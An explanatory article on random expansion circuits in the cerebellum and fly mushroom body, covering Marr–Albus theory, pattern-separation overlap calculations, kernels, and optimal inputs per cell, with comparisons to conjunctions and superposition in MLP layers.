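# Random expansion layers in the cerebellum and the insect mushroom body as a model for conjunctions in neural networks

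## The expansion circuit and the problem of detecting combinations

The cerebellum is a structure at the back of the vertebrate brain that helps to control and learn movement. The mushroom body is a much smaller structure in the insect brain, where flies and bees learn which smells to approach and which to avoid. In both, a small set of input fibres connects to a far larger set of neurons, each of which samples only a few inputs, and these neurons converge onto a small number of output cells. Dorrell and Latham (2026), in *Mapping Connectomic Structure to Function(s) in Cerebellar-like Networks using Kernel Regression*, list further examples in the dentate gyrus of mammals and the electrosensory system of electric fish.

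The middle stage is an expansion layer, which has more neurons than inputs. Theorists have long modelled its wiring as random. Artificial neural networks often contain a layer of the same shape, the hidden layer of a multilayer perceptron (MLP). In the late 1960s, cerebellar theorists took up the question of how many combinations of inputs a layer of a given size can make available to the next stage. Researchers trying to work out what artificial networks compute now face the same question.

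### What a weighted sum can and cannot do

A conjunction is a function that is true only when two or more given inputs are active together. The simplest is the logical AND of two binary inputs, x1 and x2, which is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Their exclusive or (XOR) is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

Suppose a cell computes a weighted sum, g(x1, x2) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b. For any weights, g(0,0) + g(1,1) equals g(1,0) + g(0,1), because both are w1 + w2 + 2b. For AND, these two sums should be 1 and 0, so no weighted sum computes it exactly. The closest is (x1 + x2)/2 − 1/4, which is off by 1/4 on each of the four inputs. For XOR, the two sums should be 0 and 2, and the closest weighted sum is the constant 1/2, which gives the same output for every input.

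Adding a threshold to a weighted sum of two binary inputs lets it compute AND but not XOR. The sum x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5 only when both inputs are on, so AND is linearly separable, meaning that a threshold on some weighted sum separates the true cases from the false ones. For XOR, the weighted sums for (1,0) and (0,1) would have to be above the threshold, and those for (0,0) and (1,1) at or below it. This is impossible because the weighted sums in each pair add up to the same total, w1 + w2.

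These limits matter because the last stage of the circuit is, to a first approximation, a linear readout, meaning a weighted sum of the expansion layer's activity, perhaps with a constant added. In an artificial network, a later layer may compute the readout, or a researcher may fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to the activity. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) require the readout's value to be within a small error ε of the true 0 or 1 on every input, which is a stricter condition than separability. They require this because a separable feature can have an arbitrarily thin margin, and the next layer may be unable to compute even an AND of two such features.

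Adding one hidden neuron solves this problem. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. For the inputs (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), x1 + x2 − 1 equals −1, 0, 0 and 1, so h = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is exactly AND. A linear readout that receives h along with x1 and x2 can then compute XOR as x1 + x2 − 2h, which equals 0, 1, 1 and 0.

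A layer with one neuron for each pair of N inputs needs N(N − 1)/2 neurons, which is 499,500 for 1,000 inputs and about 50 million for 10,000. One neuron per triple would require about 166 million for 1,000 inputs. *Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses the "universal AND" task, in which every pairwise AND must be readable from one layer, and notes that a layer with fewer neurons than pairs cannot compute each pair separately. Neurons then have to contribute to computing several pairs at once.

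### The circuit in two brains

Mossy fibres are axons that bring the cerebellum its input, including sensory and motor signals, from the brainstem, the spinal cord and elsewhere. The claw-like dendrites of granule cells grip the fibres' endings. Granule cells are the most numerous neurons in the brain, but each has only a few dendrites. *Structured sampling of molecularly classified mossy fiber inputs by cerebellar granule cells* (Han, Meral and Lichtman, 2026) reports an average of 4.00 mossy-fibre terminals per granule cell (standard deviation 0.65) in the 53 mouse cells that could be traced completely.

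A granule cell's axon rises towards the surface of the cerebellar cortex, splits, and runs as a parallel fibre through the dendritic trees of many Purkinje cells, which are the cortex's only output. In textbook models, each Purkinje cell connects to every parallel fibre within reach. Holtrup, Khajeh and Lee (2026), in *Random innervation of cerebellar Purkinje cells*, found that in the mouse each Purkinje cell connects to only about half of the fibres that touch it, in a pattern very close to what independent random choices would produce.

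Golgi cells inhibit granule cells. *A computational model of the cerebellar granular layer* distinguishes two routes for this inhibition. Mossy fibres excite Golgi cells directly, which produces feedforward inhibition, and active granule cells also excite them, which produces delayed feedback inhibition. The teaching signal arrives through climbing fibres. Each Purkinje cell has one climbing fibre, and when it fires, the parallel-fibre synapses that were active shortly before weaken. Marr (1969) and James Albus (1971) used this anatomy to develop the theory that a Purkinje cell learns to recognise patterns of mossy-fibre activity.

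The best-studied input to the fruit fly's mushroom body is smell. Each olfactory receptor neuron carries one type of receptor protein, and neurons with the same type send their axons to the same glomerulus, one of about 50 small knots of tissue. Projection neurons relay the activity of each glomerulus to the mushroom body's Kenyon cells, which correspond to granule cells. Each Kenyon cell has about seven inputs. A single giant inhibitory neuron, the anterior paired lateral (APL) neuron, has the same role as the Golgi cells. Kenyon cells excite it and it inhibits them all in return, so only 5 to 10% of them are active at a time.

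Mushroom body output neurons receive input from the Kenyon cells. *The neuronal architecture of the mushroom body* distinguishes 21 types of output neuron, whose dendrites divide the bundle of Kenyon-cell axons into 15 compartments, and 20 types of dopamine neuron, each of which reaches one or two compartments. Dopamine is the teaching signal. *Localized inhibition in the Drosophila mushroom body* describes how, when a fly learns about an odour, dopamine neurons change the connections between Kenyon cells and output neurons only in the compartments they reach.

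Theorists have settled on one set of round numbers for each circuit. Let N be the number of inputs, M the number of expansion neurons and K the number of inputs each one samples. The fly has N = 50, M = 2,000 and K of about 7. For the rat cerebellum, theorists usually count only the mossy fibres and granule cells upstream of a single Purkinje cell. This gives N = 7,000 mossy fibres and M = 209,000 granule cells, an estimate that goes back to Tyrrell and Willshaw's *Cerebellar Cortex* (1992). K is about 4. The expansion ratio M/N is 40 in the fly and about 30 in the rat.

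Real brains vary around these values. Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, counted 1,917 Kenyon cells in one hemisphere of one fly, and 2,580 and 2,597 in the two hemispheres of another. N = 50 refers to odour channels rather than cells, since about 130 projection neurons of 58 types feed the mushroom body. K also varied between the flies. One type of Kenyon cell received input from 8.8 projection-neuron types on average in the first fly but fewer than 6 in the second, which had almost twice as many cells of that type.

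With the round numbers, the shortage of neurons is much more severe in the rat than in the fly. The fly's 50 channels form only 1,225 pairs, so it has more Kenyon cells than pairs, though fewer than the 19,600 triples. A Kenyon cell with seven inputs covers 21 pairs, and under random wiring each pair converges on about 34 cells. The rat's 7,000 mossy fibres form 24.5 million pairs. A granule cell with four inputs covers six pairs, so the 209,000 granule cells that could send input to this Purkinje cell cover at most 1.25 million, or about 5%. The Purkinje cell cannot learn about the other pairs as pairs, because none of these granule cells receives both inputs.

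### An MLP layer beside them

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) defines an MLP layer as ReLU(Az + b), where z is the vector of inputs, A is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants called biases. Each neuron multiplies every input by a separate weight, adds the products and its bias, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The AND neuron above has two weights of 1, all others 0, and a bias of −1. Another matrix of output weights then multiplies the layer's outputs.

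| Stage | Cerebellum | Fly mushroom body | MLP layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Mossy fibres | Projection neurons | Input vector |
| Sampling | About 4 inputs per cell | About 7 inputs per cell | A weight from every input to every neuron |
| Expansion layer | Granule cells | Kenyon cells | Hidden neurons |
| Threshold | Cell threshold and Golgi-cell inhibition | Cell threshold and APL inhibition | ReLU with a learned bias |
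| Readout | Purkinje cells | Output neurons | Output weights |
| Teaching signal | Climbing fibre | Dopamine | Gradient of the training error |

The two brain circuits differ from an MLP mainly in which weights change during learning. In the classical account of both circuits, the input wiring stays as development left it, and the teaching signal adjusts only the synapses onto the output cell. Machine-learning researchers call such an expansion layer random features. An MLP also starts from random weights, but training then changes all of them. Backpropagation, the standard method, computes how a small change in each weight would affect the final error, and training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the error. If a task depends on inputs 12 and 340 together, training can produce a neuron that detects exactly that pair. A granule cell can detect it only if its four dendrites happen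 to receive both inputs. A theorem about random wiring therefore describes what a layer can support before its input weights are trained, but does not determine what training will produce.

The classical account is an idealisation. *Representation learning in cerebellum-like structures* (Rudelt, Mikulasch and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that the synapses onto granule cells and Kenyon cells also strengthen and weaken with experience, and that reward or punishment can guide these changes. In flies, for instance, forming a lasting memory of an odour increases the number of Kenyon cells that respond to it. These mechanisms depend on activity at the synapse together with a neuromodulator such as dopamine, whereas backpropagation computes a separate error derivative for every weight. The two still differ substantially, but the difference is smaller than one between fixed and learned weights.

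### Sparse codes, features and two kinds of interference

The coding level, f, is the fraction of expansion neurons active for a typical input, and a code with a low f is sparse. Suppose f is 5% in the fly, with each odour activating a random, independent set of 100 of the 2,000 Kenyon cells. Two odours will then share about 100 × 100 / 2,000 = 5 cells. At f = 50%, each odour would activate 1,000 cells and two odours would share about 500.

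The overlap decides how far one memory disturbs another. Dorrell and Latham work through the simplest case, in which the circuit learns a single association: expansion pattern y1 should produce output z1. The smallest readout weights that achieve this are proportional to y1 itself, and any other pattern y then produces z1 multiplied by (y1·y)/(y1·y1). For cells that are simply on or off, that factor is the share of the first odour's cells that the second odour also activates. In the sparse code the second odour inherits 5% of the first one's response, in the dense code half. If the first odour predicts a shock and the second predicts sugar, half a response is a serious error. This is interference between stored patterns: an error in recalling one learned association that comes from others stored in the same readout weights. (Between two variants of one smell, the same spillover would be useful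 generalisation.)

The second kind of interference arises when several things are present at once, even without any memories. The terms used to describe it come from research on artificial networks. A feature is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as "this text is in French", and it can be either present or absent, or vary by degree. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) shaped the current use of the word in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They considered stricter definitions without committing to any, but proposed that networks tend to represent a feature as a direction. A layer's activity is then a sum of vectors, one for each feature present, each scaled by how strongly that feature is present.

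A layer of D dimensions can hold only D directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, a layer represents more than D features by using directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

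Neighbours among those five directions are 72 degrees apart, so if the directions have unit length, the dot product of two neighbours is cos 72°, or about 0.31. When one feature is active, a readout along a neighbouring direction therefore gives 0.31 instead of 0. A ReLU with a bias of −0.31 removes that error. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are active, the readout gives 0.62, and the same bias leaves an error of 0.31. This is interference between active features, an error in reading one feature or conjunction that comes from other features active on the same input. Sparseness makes superposition practical because rare features are seldom active together.

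Terminology varies between papers. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses "interference" for the overlap between directions, whether or not anything is active. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) instead describes cross-talk from other active features, which is the error this overlap causes.

Detecting conjunctions causes the same cross-talk even when every input has its own line. A neuron that computes ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 1) from three features responds correctly when features 1 and 2 are on together, but it gives the same response to features 1 and 3. A Kenyon cell that fired whenever any two of its seven channels were active would confuse 21 pairs in this way. A readout cannot tell the pairs apart from that cell alone, but it can do so by comparing many cells that share one pair and differ in their other inputs.

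## How granule cells separate overlapping patterns in the theories of Marr and Albus

Two moments in a movement can require different commands even when most of the same mossy fibres are active in both. A Purkinje cell that received input directly from the mossy fibres would apply much of what it learned about one moment to the other. In *A Theory of Cerebellar Cortex*, Marr (1969) proposed that the granule cells reduce this overlap before the Purkinje cell learns from the input.

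In Marr's theory, each cell of the inferior olive, the brainstem nucleus that sends out the climbing fibres, corresponds to one small "elemental movement" of a limb or finger. While an animal practises an action, the cerebrum issues the commands, and a climbing fibre fires whenever its elemental movement is due. The Purkinje cell learns the mossy-fibre pattern present at that moment, which Marr called the context. After enough practice, the context alone triggers the movement. The movement changes the state of the body, which produces a new context that other Purkinje cells respond to, so the action continues without further commands.

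### Codons and the overlap calculation

Marr called any subset of the active mossy fibres a codon. A granule cell that fires only when all four of its inputs are active detects one codon of size four, which is a conjunction of four inputs.

Suppose that s mossy fibres are active in each of two patterns, and that the second pattern keeps a fraction q of the first one's active fibres. Take a granule cell that needs all K of its inputs, and suppose that it fires for the first pattern. Its inputs are then K of the s active fibres, and under random wiring every choice of K is equally likely. It also fires for the second pattern if all K lie among the qs shared fibres. The probability of this is

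C(qs, K) / C(s, K) = [qs(qs − 1)…(qs − K + 1)] / [s(s − 1)…(s − K + 1)],

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. When s is much larger than K, each of the K factors is close to q, so the result is close to q^K. For K = 4, two patterns that share 80% of their active fibres share only 41% of their active granule cells, and two that share half share 6%. The approximation is already good at s = 100, where the exact value for q = 0.8 is 0.403.

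A granule cell may also fire when only some of its inputs are active. If few mossy fibres are active overall, the exponent is then the cell's threshold, R, rather than K. For example, when a cell with four inputs and a threshold of two fires for a sparse pattern, it almost always has exactly two active inputs, so it usually stops firing if either becomes inactive.

| Shared fraction of active mossy fibres | R = 1 | R = 2 | R = 3 | R = 4 |
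|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

A higher threshold separates patterns better but leaves fewer granule cells active. Marr guessed that 7,000 mossy fibres reach one Purkinje cell through 200,000 granule cells. He assumed that half of the granule cells have four inputs and half have five, and calculated how many would fire. With 300 active mossy fibres, a threshold of 2 activates about 2,900 granule cells and a threshold of 3 only 109. With 1,300 active fibres, a threshold of 3 activates nearly 9,000 and a threshold of 4 about 700. Marr wanted as few active cells as possible, but at least 500 so that inhibitory neurons could estimate their number reliably. By that standard, the threshold reaches 4 only when nearly a fifth of the mossy fibres are active, so the 41% figure applies to large inputs.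 At 300 active fibres the threshold would be 2, and patterns that overlap by 80% would still share about 64% of their granule cells.

In Marr's theory, Golgi cells adjust the granule cells' threshold. Direct input from the mossy fibres lets them set a first value quickly, and slower feedback from the granule cells makes them raise it if too many granule cells are active.

In Marr's theory, the synapses from mossy fibres onto granule cells stay fixed because Marr thought that letting them learn would add little. Each granule cell contacts at least 300 Purkinje cells, and each of those probably learns about 200 patterns. If learning could strengthen a mossy-fibre synapse, at least one of those patterns would almost certainly do so, so the synapse might as well be strong from the start. This argument assumes that learning only strengthens synapses.

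Learning takes place at the synapses between the parallel fibres and the Purkinje cell. A synapse strengthens when its parallel fibre and the climbing fibre are active at about the same time. The Purkinje cell later fires if nearly all of its active parallel fibres have strengthened synapses. Its firing can depend on this proportion because two further kinds of inhibitory neuron, stellate and basket cells, inhibit it more when more parallel fibres are active.

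### Albus, the perceptron and the direction of learning

Albus (1971), in *A Theory of Cerebellar Function*, independently proposed much the same circuit, based on the perceptron, a learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in 1958. A perceptron has sensory cells, association cells with fixed connections from the sensory cells, and a response cell that compares a weighted sum of the association cells' activity with a threshold. Training changes only the weights onto the response cell. The weights from active association cells increase if the response cell wrongly stays silent, decrease if it wrongly fires, and stay the same if it is right. Albus matched these three layers to mossy fibres, granule cells and Purkinje cells. Brunel, Hakim and Nadal (2025), in *From the perceptron to the cerebellum*, credit Marr as well as Albus with treating the Purkinje cell as a perceptron. Marr's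 Purkinje cell fits that description, but the word "perceptron" does not appear in his paper.

Albus was mainly concerned with the size of the association layer. A layer with one cell for each of the 2^N possible input patterns would allow any classification, but it would need impossibly many cells, and training on one pattern would not affect the response to any other. Albus proposed an "expansion recoder" of intermediate size, with 100N association cells, of which at most 1% are active at once. Each weight then affects the response to only about 1% of patterns, so it seldom needs changing, and its first change is likely to be in the right direction.

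Albus illustrated the benefit with XOR, recoding the four input patterns onto five cells: 01 becomes 00100, 10 becomes 01001, 00 becomes 10000 and 11 becomes 00010. No two of these codes share an active cell, so the response cell can learn the task with at most one adjustment per pattern. Albus picked these codes by hand. He also simulated a granular layer with 20 mossy fibres and 2,000 granule cells, about 1% of which were active. When two inputs were very similar, some granule cells responded to both in the same way and others responded entirely differently.

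The two theories differ most sharply in the direction of learning. In Marr's theory, a Purkinje cell learns to fire in the right context. Because Purkinje cells inhibit their targets, Marr had to assume that some later stage turns this inhibition into a command to move. In Albus's theory, active parallel-fibre synapses weaken when the climbing fibre fires, so the Purkinje cell learns to pause, which releases its targets from inhibition.

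Albus gave three arguments that learning should weaken the parallel-fibre synapses onto Purkinje cells. First, climbing-fibre input already makes a Purkinje cell pause, so for the cell to pause without it, the parallel fibres must excite it less. Second, perceptron training works by correcting errors, and a synapse can more easily register that its cell has fired wrongly than that it has wrongly stayed silent. Third, weakening is more stable. If joint activity strengthened a synapse, the cell would fire more, which would strengthen the synapse further, until with enough practice every synapse reached its maximum and the memory was lost. Weakening slows down by itself, because a weaker synapse contributes less to the error. Albus also proposed that the parallel-fibre synapses onto basket and stellate cells weaken, so that learning could reduce inhibition of the Purkinje cell as well as excitation.

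Experiments have favoured Albus's view that the climbing fibre weakens the synapses between parallel fibres and Purkinje cells. Brunel and colleagues trace the evidence to Masao Ito's group, which showed in 1982 that joint activity of climbing and parallel fibres depresses these synapses. The synapses also strengthen, but when the climbing fibre is inactive, as Sanger, Yamashita and Kawato (2020) point out in *Expansion coding and computation in the cerebellum*. This evidence doesn't undermine Marr's account of the granule cells, although he wrote that without strengthening by the climbing fibre "the theory collapses". The overlap calculation concerns only which granule cells fire, and a Purkinje cell can mark a pattern by either weakening or strengthening its synapses.

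### The overlap curve as a kernel

A kernel measures how similar two inputs are after they have passed through the expansion layer. If h(x) is the list of granule-cell activities that input x produces, the kernel is the dot product k(x, x′) = h(x)·h(x′). For on-off cells, this is the number of cells active for both inputs. Dividing it by the number active for one of them gives the overlap derived above, which is q^K for cells that need all their inputs. In Brunel and colleagues' geometric description, the cosine of the angle between the two patterns is q among the mossy fibres and about q^K among the granule cells.

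The kernel determines how a readout generalises. Suppose that a readout starts with all its weights at zero and learns patterns x1, x2 and so on by adding a multiple a1 of h(x1) to its weights, then a2 of h(x2), and so on. Its response to any input x is then

g(x) = a1·k(x1, x) + a2·k(x2, x) + …

The formula no longer includes the individual granule cells. Each learned pattern contributes to the response in proportion to its similarity to the new input, as measured by the kernel, so this readout would behave the same way with any two layers that have the same kernel.

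Suppose that context A should produce +1 and context B should produce −1, that they share 80% of their active mossy fibres, and that the kernel is scaled so that each pattern has similarity 1 with itself. A readout that learned both contexts directly from the mossy fibres would respond to A with 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If it learned them through granule cells that need all four of their inputs, the interference from B would fall to 0.41 and the response to A would be 1 − 0.41 = 0.59, so the readout could tolerate much more noise.

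The same steep curve also reduces useful generalisation. If A is the only pattern learned, a slightly altered version of A that keeps 80% of its active fibres gets a response of 0.41 instead of 0.8. In the extreme case, Albus's layer of 2^N cells, the kernel is 1 for identical inputs and 0 for all others, which prevents both interference and generalisation. Marr accepted much of this loss, and wrote that mossy-fibre activity must be "virtually the same" when the cerebellum performs a movement as when it learned it. His scheme does generalise to an input containing only some of the fibres of a learned pattern. If the Golgi cells set the same granule-cell threshold for both, this input activates only granule cells that the full pattern also activated. The Purkinje cell then treats the input as learned, because its own threshold follows the number of active parallel fibres.

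Sanger and colleagues extend the idea from on-off signals to graded ones. If a granule cell responds nonlinearly to the sum of four firing rates, its output can contain products of those rates, and a Purkinje cell that adds up many granule cells can approximate a polynomial of up to fourth order. Controlling movement requires such products. For instance, when an arm swings, some of the forces at one joint depend on the product of two joints' speeds.

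One simulation had 400 mossy fibres, 20,000 granule cells and one Purkinje cell, which had to learn a smooth nonlinear function of four variables. The Purkinje cell learned the function within 2,000 examples when the granule cells multiplied their four inputs, but never learned it when they added them. Adding inputs in 20,000 different ways lets the Purkinje cell compute nothing that it couldn't compute from a weighted sum of the mossy fibres. The benefit therefore comes from the nonlinearity, and the large number of cells only allows many different nonlinear combinations. The simulation tested the Purkinje cell on the inputs used in training, so it doesn't show how well the cell would generalise.

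### Activity that changes during a movement

In both theories, the Purkinje cell's response depends only on the current mossy-fibre input, which Brunel and colleagues call a major drawback. Their example is eyeblink conditioning, in which an animal hears a tone or sees a light, receives a puff of air to the eye some time later, and learns to close the eye just before the puff. By then the signal from the tone may have ended, so the Purkinje cell would have no input from it to respond to.

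Marr and Albus explained sequences of movements by proposing that each movement creates the context for the next. This works for actions in which the body keeps moving, but an animal that sits still between the tone and the air puff produces no such chain of contexts.

The circuit itself may generate the change over time. In 1982 Fujita proposed that the cerebellum filters its inputs over many time spans, from which Purkinje cells can select. *An emergent temporal basis set robustly supports cerebellar time-series learning* (Gilmer, Farries and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version by Mauk and Buonomano, in which a constant mossy-fibre pattern sets off a changing sequence of granule-cell patterns, called a temporal basis set. The Purkinje cell learns whichever pattern is present at the right delay. Candidate mechanisms include Golgi-cell inhibition and excitatory neurons called unipolar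 brush cells, which relay mossy-fibre signals to granule cells with varied time courses. In a simulation that Brunel and colleagues reproduce, without brush cells the granule cells all responded at nearly the same point in the cycle of a slowly oscillating input, but their responses spread widely over the cycle when brush cells were included.

Gilmer and colleagues modelled mossy fibres whose activity varies over time, as it does during movement. Each granule cell in the model averaged four randomly fluctuating inputs and passed on whatever exceeded a threshold. Different cells crossed the threshold at different times, so their activity formed a temporal basis set without any special timing mechanism. A model Purkinje cell learned complicated target signals faster and more accurately from the granule cells than from the mossy fibres alone. It learned best at intermediate thresholds, with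 a fairly large share of granule cells active, rather than with the very sparse code that Marr and Albus had expected.

This answers the objection for movements but not for the motionless animal waiting for the puff. The granule cells in this model have no memory, so a constant input gives a constant output. Timing the wait requires something like brush cells or Golgi-cell dynamics. Once the circuit supplies signals with different delays, the static calculation applies at each moment, and a granule cell can detect the conjunction of a current signal with a delayed one.

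### Plasticity, structure and the current state of the theory

*Challenging Marr's theory of the cerebellum* (2016) lists other features that the theory omits. The timing of individual spikes may carry information, as well as their rate. The circuit oscillates and resonates, Purkinje cells do more than add up their inputs linearly, learning also occurs at synapses that climbing fibres do not control, and the wiring has structure beyond simple statistical rules.

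The objection about learning applies most directly to the expansion layer, because synapses between mossy fibres and granule cells do change. Sanger and colleagues reply that the human cerebellum has about 10 trillion synapses from granule cells onto Purkinje cells and only about 200 billion from mossy fibres onto granule cells, so most of the capacity for memory is at the synapses onto Purkinje cells, as Marr and Albus proposed. But plasticity at the input could also change which conjunctions the layer detects, an effect that a count of synapses does not measure. Sanger and colleagues suggest that plasticity could favour useful combinations of mossy fibres, since many random combinations never occur in an animal's life or are of little use. Marr's argument for fixed synapses does not rule this out, because he considered only strengthening.

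They also argue that the theory does not depend on a sparse, unchanging code, and that evidence against such a code therefore does not refute it. This is true of the general claim that a nonlinear expansion lets a Purkinje cell learn functions it could not otherwise learn. The argument does not apply to the q^K curve, which requires high thresholds. If granule cells fire whenever one or two of their inputs are active, the kernel is much flatter and similar patterns stay similar.

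Brunel and colleagues find the teaching signal in the Marr-Albus-Ito theory, as it is now called, harder to confirm than the weakening of synapses. Climbing fibres signal errors in some experiments, but they also carry information about reward, and it is unclear how each Purkinje cell could receive its own error signal during a complex movement.

Marr assumed random wiring because no data suggested a better model and it made the calculations possible, but he gave two reasons for thinking the assumption false. Terminals of the same mossy fibre cluster together, and fibres that tend to be active together probably grow near one another. He expected a real cerebellum with this structure to store at least as much as his random model.

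## How many inputs each cell samples, and how random the wiring is

Expansion cells have few inputs, and random wiring alone does not explain why. A granule cell could perhaps grow forty dendrites instead of four, and a Kenyon cell could sample most of the fly's 50 odour channels. In *Optimal Degrees of Synaptic Connectivity*, Litwin-Kumar, Harris and colleagues (2017) calculated the best number of inputs per cell for a randomly wired circuit that has to learn arbitrary associations. Their results were close to the numbers anatomists have counted.

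### Giving every cell its own set of inputs

If two expansion cells receive the same inputs at the same strength, they fire together and the second adds nothing. The chance of avoiding such duplicates follows from the birthday problem, the puzzle of how many people a room must hold before two of them probably share a birthday. Here the possible sets of inputs, C(N, K) of them, take the place of the days, and the M cells take the place of the people. The cells form about M²/2 pairs, and the two cells of any pair have the same set with probability 1/C(N, K). The probability that no two cells match is therefore about

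exp(−M² / (2·C(N, K))).

The fly's 50 channels form about 100 million possible sets of seven. Its 2,000 Kenyon cells form about 2 million pairs, so the expected number of pairs with identical inputs is 0.02, and the probability of having none is 0.98. That probability falls to 0.88 with six inputs per cell and 0.39 with five. In the cerebellum, 7,000 mossy fibres form about 57 billion possible sets of three, and the probability that all 209,000 granule cells have different sets is 0.68. With sets of four, it is above 0.999. The smallest number of inputs per cell that makes duplicates very unlikely is seven for the fly and four for the cerebellum, which are the usual numbers for Kenyon cells and granule cells.

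The agreement is striking, but the criterion seems stricter than the circuit needs. With K = 5, the fly would have on average one pair with identical inputs among its 2,000 cells, and with K = 4 about nine, which would hardly matter. At K = 2 there are only 1,225 possible sets, so most cells would have a duplicate. The argument therefore explains why K is greater than 2 much better than why it is 7.

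The number of possible input sets keeps growing until K reaches half of N, so it doesn't explain why a cell would stop at 7 inputs. Locusts do appear to sample about half. *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations* (2013) starts from the finding that a locust Kenyon cell connects to each projection neuron with probability one half, and so samples about 400 of 800. Sampling half also maximises the average number of inputs by which two cells differ, 2K(1 − K/N). But two such cells still share half of their inputs on average, and if the shared inputs make them fire together, having different input sets is not enough to make their responses distinct.

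### Dimension rises and then falls with K

Litwin-Kumar and colleagues measured how independently the cells vary by the dimension of their activity. If λ1, …, λM are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the M cells, then

dim = (λ1 + … + λM)² / (λ1² + … + λM²).

If activity varies equally in 100 directions and not at all in any other, its dimension is 100, however many cells there are. If nearly all the variation is in one direction, the dimension is close to 1. Dimension matters for learning because, other things being equal, a readout that stores random associations makes fewer errors when the dimension is higher.

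The eigenvalues can be replaced by correlations between cells. Their sum is the sum of the cells' variances, and the sum of their squares is the sum of all the squared entries of the covariance matrix. Suppose every cell has the same variance, v, and let ρ be the correlation between two different cells. The numerator is then M²v². The denominator is Mv² from the diagonal plus M(M − 1)v² times the average of ρ² from the rest. Since the average of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance, for large M this gives

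dim = 1 / (1/M + mean(ρ)² + Var(ρ)).

A small K raises the variance of ρ. With one input per cell, two cells are either identical or unrelated. In the fly, ρ is then 1 for one pair in 50 and 0 for the rest, and the dimension cannot exceed 50. A large K raises the mean of ρ instead, because two randomly wired cells share, on average, a fraction K/N of their inputs.

Between these extremes, the threshold can raise the dimension far above N. For example, if two cells have four inputs each and share two of them, the sums of their inputs have a correlation of 0.5. If each input is active half the time and each cell fires only when all four of its inputs are active, the correlation between the outputs is 0.2. With one shared input, the correlation is 0.25 between the sums and 0.07 between the outputs. Only cells with identical inputs keep a correlation of 1, so once such cells are rare, the threshold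 removes much of the remaining correlation.

The table gives the formula's results for these all-or-nothing cells, with N = 50 and M = 2,000. The inputs are independent, and for each K they are active just often enough for a cell to fire one time in 16.

| K | Average share of inputs in common | Chance that two cells have identical inputs | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1 in 50 | 49 |
| 2 | 4% | 1 in 1,225 | 225 |
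| 4 | 8% | 1 in 230,300 | 341 |
| 8 | 16% | 1 in 540 million | 247 |
| 16 | 32% | 1 in 5 trillion | 77 |

These simplifications, in particular letting the inputs become more active as K grows, affect the exact position of the peak but not the rise and fall.

M appears in the formula only as 1/M. With K = 4 in the same example, 200 cells give a dimension of 135, 2,000 cells give 341, and 20,000 give 403. The dimension cannot exceed 412 however many cells are added, because each new cell is correlated with those already there. Raising this limit requires weaker correlations or more inputs.

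Inhibition can reduce the correlations between cells' summed inputs. Suppose each cell samples K of the N inputs, and inhibition subtracts K/N times the total activity of all N inputs, which is what an average cell receives. Each cell then responds to the difference between its own summed input and that average, and the mean correlation between cells' summed inputs falls from K/N to zero. This weakens the case against a larger K.

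Connections also take up space and use energy, so Litwin-Kumar and colleagues compared circuits with the same total number of connections, M × K. The fly's 2,000 cells, with seven inputs each, have 14,000 connections, which could instead supply 3,500 cells with four inputs or 1,000 cells with fourteen. With the total fixed, the dimension for the fly is highest at K = 4 without inhibition and at K = 8 with it. Since the APL neuron inhibits all the Kenyon cells, K = 8 is the fairer value to compare with the usual count of seven. For the cerebellum, the optimum is K = 4.

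A real granule cell cannot reach all 7,000 mossy fibres, because its short dendrites end on nearby terminals. Neighbouring cells therefore share inputs more often than in the random model. When Litwin-Kumar and colleagues added this restriction, the dimension fell by roughly half, but the optimal number of inputs per cell stayed at 4.

Much of the penalty for dense wiring arises because all the synapses are excitatory. If they are also equally strong, two cells that receive every input are copies of each other. An MLP's initial random weights have both signs, so two of its neurons can share all N inputs and still be almost uncorrelated. The optimal numbers of inputs also depend on the input synapses not learning. Litwin-Kumar and colleagues found that dense wiring works better when a teaching signal trains these synapses too, so the optima give no reason to expect an MLP to end up with four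 inputs per neuron.

### Sparse wiring when the inputs are correlated

As Marr suspected, neighbouring mossy fibres often carry related signals, which lowers the dimension of the input to the granule cells. Cayco-Gajic, Clopath and Silver (2017), in *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation*, modelled a ball of granular layer 80 micrometres across, with about 180 mossy-fibre terminals and 480 granule cells. Each granule cell connected at random to terminals about 15 micrometres away. Nearby terminals tended to be active together, and the modellers could vary the distance over which this held.

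A perceptron then learned to sort activity patterns into random classes, either from the granule cells or directly from the mossy fibres. It learned faster from the granule cells when each had four inputs, but in the main comparison, granule cells with 16 inputs were worse than no expansion layer. Across all the models, the best results came with two to five inputs per cell and many active mossy fibres, where the granule cells made learning up to eight times faster.

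In the simulations, networks with four and with 16 inputs per cell made activity sparser by about the same amount on average, which did not support the usual explanation that sparse wiring produces sparser activity. Correlating the inputs reduced this sparsening but increased the advantage of learning from the granule cells. The overall spread of the activity patterns predicted learning speed better than sparseness did, but it overestimated the performance of the densely wired networks.

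The missing factor was correlation, which Cayco-Gajic and colleagues measured by how elongated the cloud of activity patterns was. Like the dimension, this measure is calculated from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Densely wired granule cells shared more inputs and had much more elongated activity. With sparse wiring and correlated inputs, the granule cells' activity was often less elongated than that of the mossy fibres, so the layer had removed some of the incoming correlation. To separate the effects of the wiring and the threshold, they also ran the network with linear cells. The wiring alone always added correlation, and the threshold reduced it.

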